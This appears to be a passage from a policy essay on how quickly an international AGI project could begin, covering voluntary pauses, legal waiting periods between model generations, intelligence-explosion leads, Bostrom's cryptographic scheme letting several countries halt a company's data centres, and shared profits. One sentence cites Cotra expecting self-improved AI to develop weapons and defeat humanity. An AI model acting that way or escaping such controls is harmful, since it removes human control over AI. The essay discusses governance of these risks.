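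Their support has not yet produced a common limit. OpenAI's leaders proposed in November that no superintelligence should exceed people's abilities by more than a set amount, which companies could raise as safety methods improved. They did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether competitors may legally agree to slow down together.

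The companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have nearer deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures might reveal dangerous behaviour, but they don't limit how fast a company can train new models.

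Amodei's proposed legal waiting period could gain more time than the pauses did. Companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, with an exception for safety and security research.

Suppose that companies normally produce a new generation of models every six months and that the full wait is added to the time each one takes. Both assumptions are generous, since researchers could keep using the previous model.

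| Waiting period | Delay after two generations | Delay after four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 1 month | About 2 months |
| 60 days | About 4 months | About 8 months |
| 90 days | About 6 months | About 12 months |

If a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive in December 2027, two AI generations from now, a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation could delay it to between April and June 2028. A contract agreed within a year would then be ready just in time, but the interim body would still be well over a year late. Congress would also have to pass the law almost immediately, and the calculation excludes companies in other countries.

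Lifland (2026) thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The American lead over China is much shorter, so he expects a long enough slowdown will require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

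A slowdown that lasted for years would give even a completely new organisation time to start. But governments would first have to negotiate it, and AI would keep advancing during the talks unless development had already paused. Companies have shown that they can pause work quickly when they want to, but none has paused for as long as it took to negotiate Intelsat.

### What a late project could still do

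A late start matters most if the first developer gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up or bargain with it. MacAskill thinks countries that knew AGI was close would fear losing all power if others developed it first. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, expects that AI systems that had improved themselves could quickly develop new weapons and easily defeat humanity in a conflict.

If AI sped up research, a short lead in time could become a large lead in ability. With research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to 30 months of progress at the old rate. A joint lab that reached the same starting point a year after the leader would be behind by ten years of progress at the old rate.

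But the lead might not last. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model weights. Theft would make it harder for one developer to dominate the others, but a late project would then face several rivals with very powerful AI instead of one. A milder intelligence explosion, which MacAskill now finds more likely, would also leave latecomers closer to the leader.

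A project that was too late to build the first AGI could still train later models. MacAskill argues that much more safety research will be possible once AI can do it, so he especially wants extra time after that point. He thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. A project that started between the first automated AI researcher and superintelligence might therefore be well timed, if it could make the leading developer slow down. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, that period could last less than a year, which is too short to leave the start of negotiations until then.

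A joint lab that started late would probably stay behind unless it controlled the leading developer. Bostrom doubts that any CERN-like project feasible today would be big enough to have a commanding lead, even though it might use a significant share of the world's computers and researchers. Gaining such a lead would be harder still after a company had automated its own research.

The project could govern how people use AI without building any. On the interim schedule, the agreement would be in force in December 2028, a year before the lab was ready to train. Members could use that year to decide when companies may release their most powerful models. They could also adopt a rule from MacAskill's draft treaty that forbids AI loyal to a single country or person. They would need national laws to make companies obey, above all in the United States.

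Bostrom describes a technical measure that could give other countries some power over an existing company. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of the countries sent signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for example, it would take at least six countries to stop the computers. The company or its host would have to agree to install the system, and would be most likely to agree before it had a decisive lead.

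Sharing the benefits is the least urgent task, because governments can distribute money years after somebody has earned it. But a late project would have no profits of its own to share. The United States could tax its AI companies and send some of the money abroad as foreign aid, as Bostrom suggests, though other countries would then depend on its generosity.

Governments would get better terms by signing early, while nobody knows which company or country will build AGI first. Each has less to lose by promising to share profits when it might end up receiving a share instead. MacAskill's draft already promises countries in good standing a fraction of the profits and a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable. Governments could agree to share these benefits now, even if they expected the joint lab to open too late to build the first AGI.

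### Why the fastest schedule depends most on one company

Bostrom claims in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* that his model has advantages over designs based on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close. Treaties would be slower and harder to arrange, and private investors could supply much of the money. Governments could still add a treaty later, when they were ready. In a preamble to a later version of the paper, he describes the model as basically the status quo and says he does not have very high conviction in it.

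The situation has since moved slightly closer to his position. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, so the public can now own part of a frontier lab.

He is right that a company which already trains frontier models needs no start-up time. But his proposal is fast largely because it puts off the international part. Special voting shares for other governments, American promises not to nationalise the company, and agreements on chip exports would all take negotiation. A foreign government that bought ordinary shares today would get some of the profits but very little influence over how the company trained its AI.

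Bostrom also expects normal rule-making to be too slow during an intelligence explosion. Officials might have to hold regular meetings with the company's leaders or work inside its offices. This could keep the host government well informed, but the other countries would have no one there unless they had negotiated places in advance.

The contract schedule has the same weakness. It takes 27 months instead of 91 mainly because one lab already has the researchers, the code and the computers. If that lab delayed its training, as Anthropic has just done, or preferred to work on its own products, the project could do little but wait. The lab's host government could also block development, restrict sales or decide which employees get security clearance. In February the United States designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses. A similar dispute during the project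 would be between its largest member and its only developer.

In the schedules above, an interim body with its own staff is ready nine months later than a contracted lab. That delay seems reasonable if it avoids dependence on a single company, but it would grow to 21 months if the new team needed two years to reach the frontier instead of the one year assumed here.

The members could also start by contracting an existing lab and train their own team during the contract, much as INTELSAT built up its management during the six years that Comsat remained its contractor. The lab would have little reason to prepare its own replacement, so the members would need to put the handover date, the training of their staff and a licence to the code into the first contract, before they depended on the lab.
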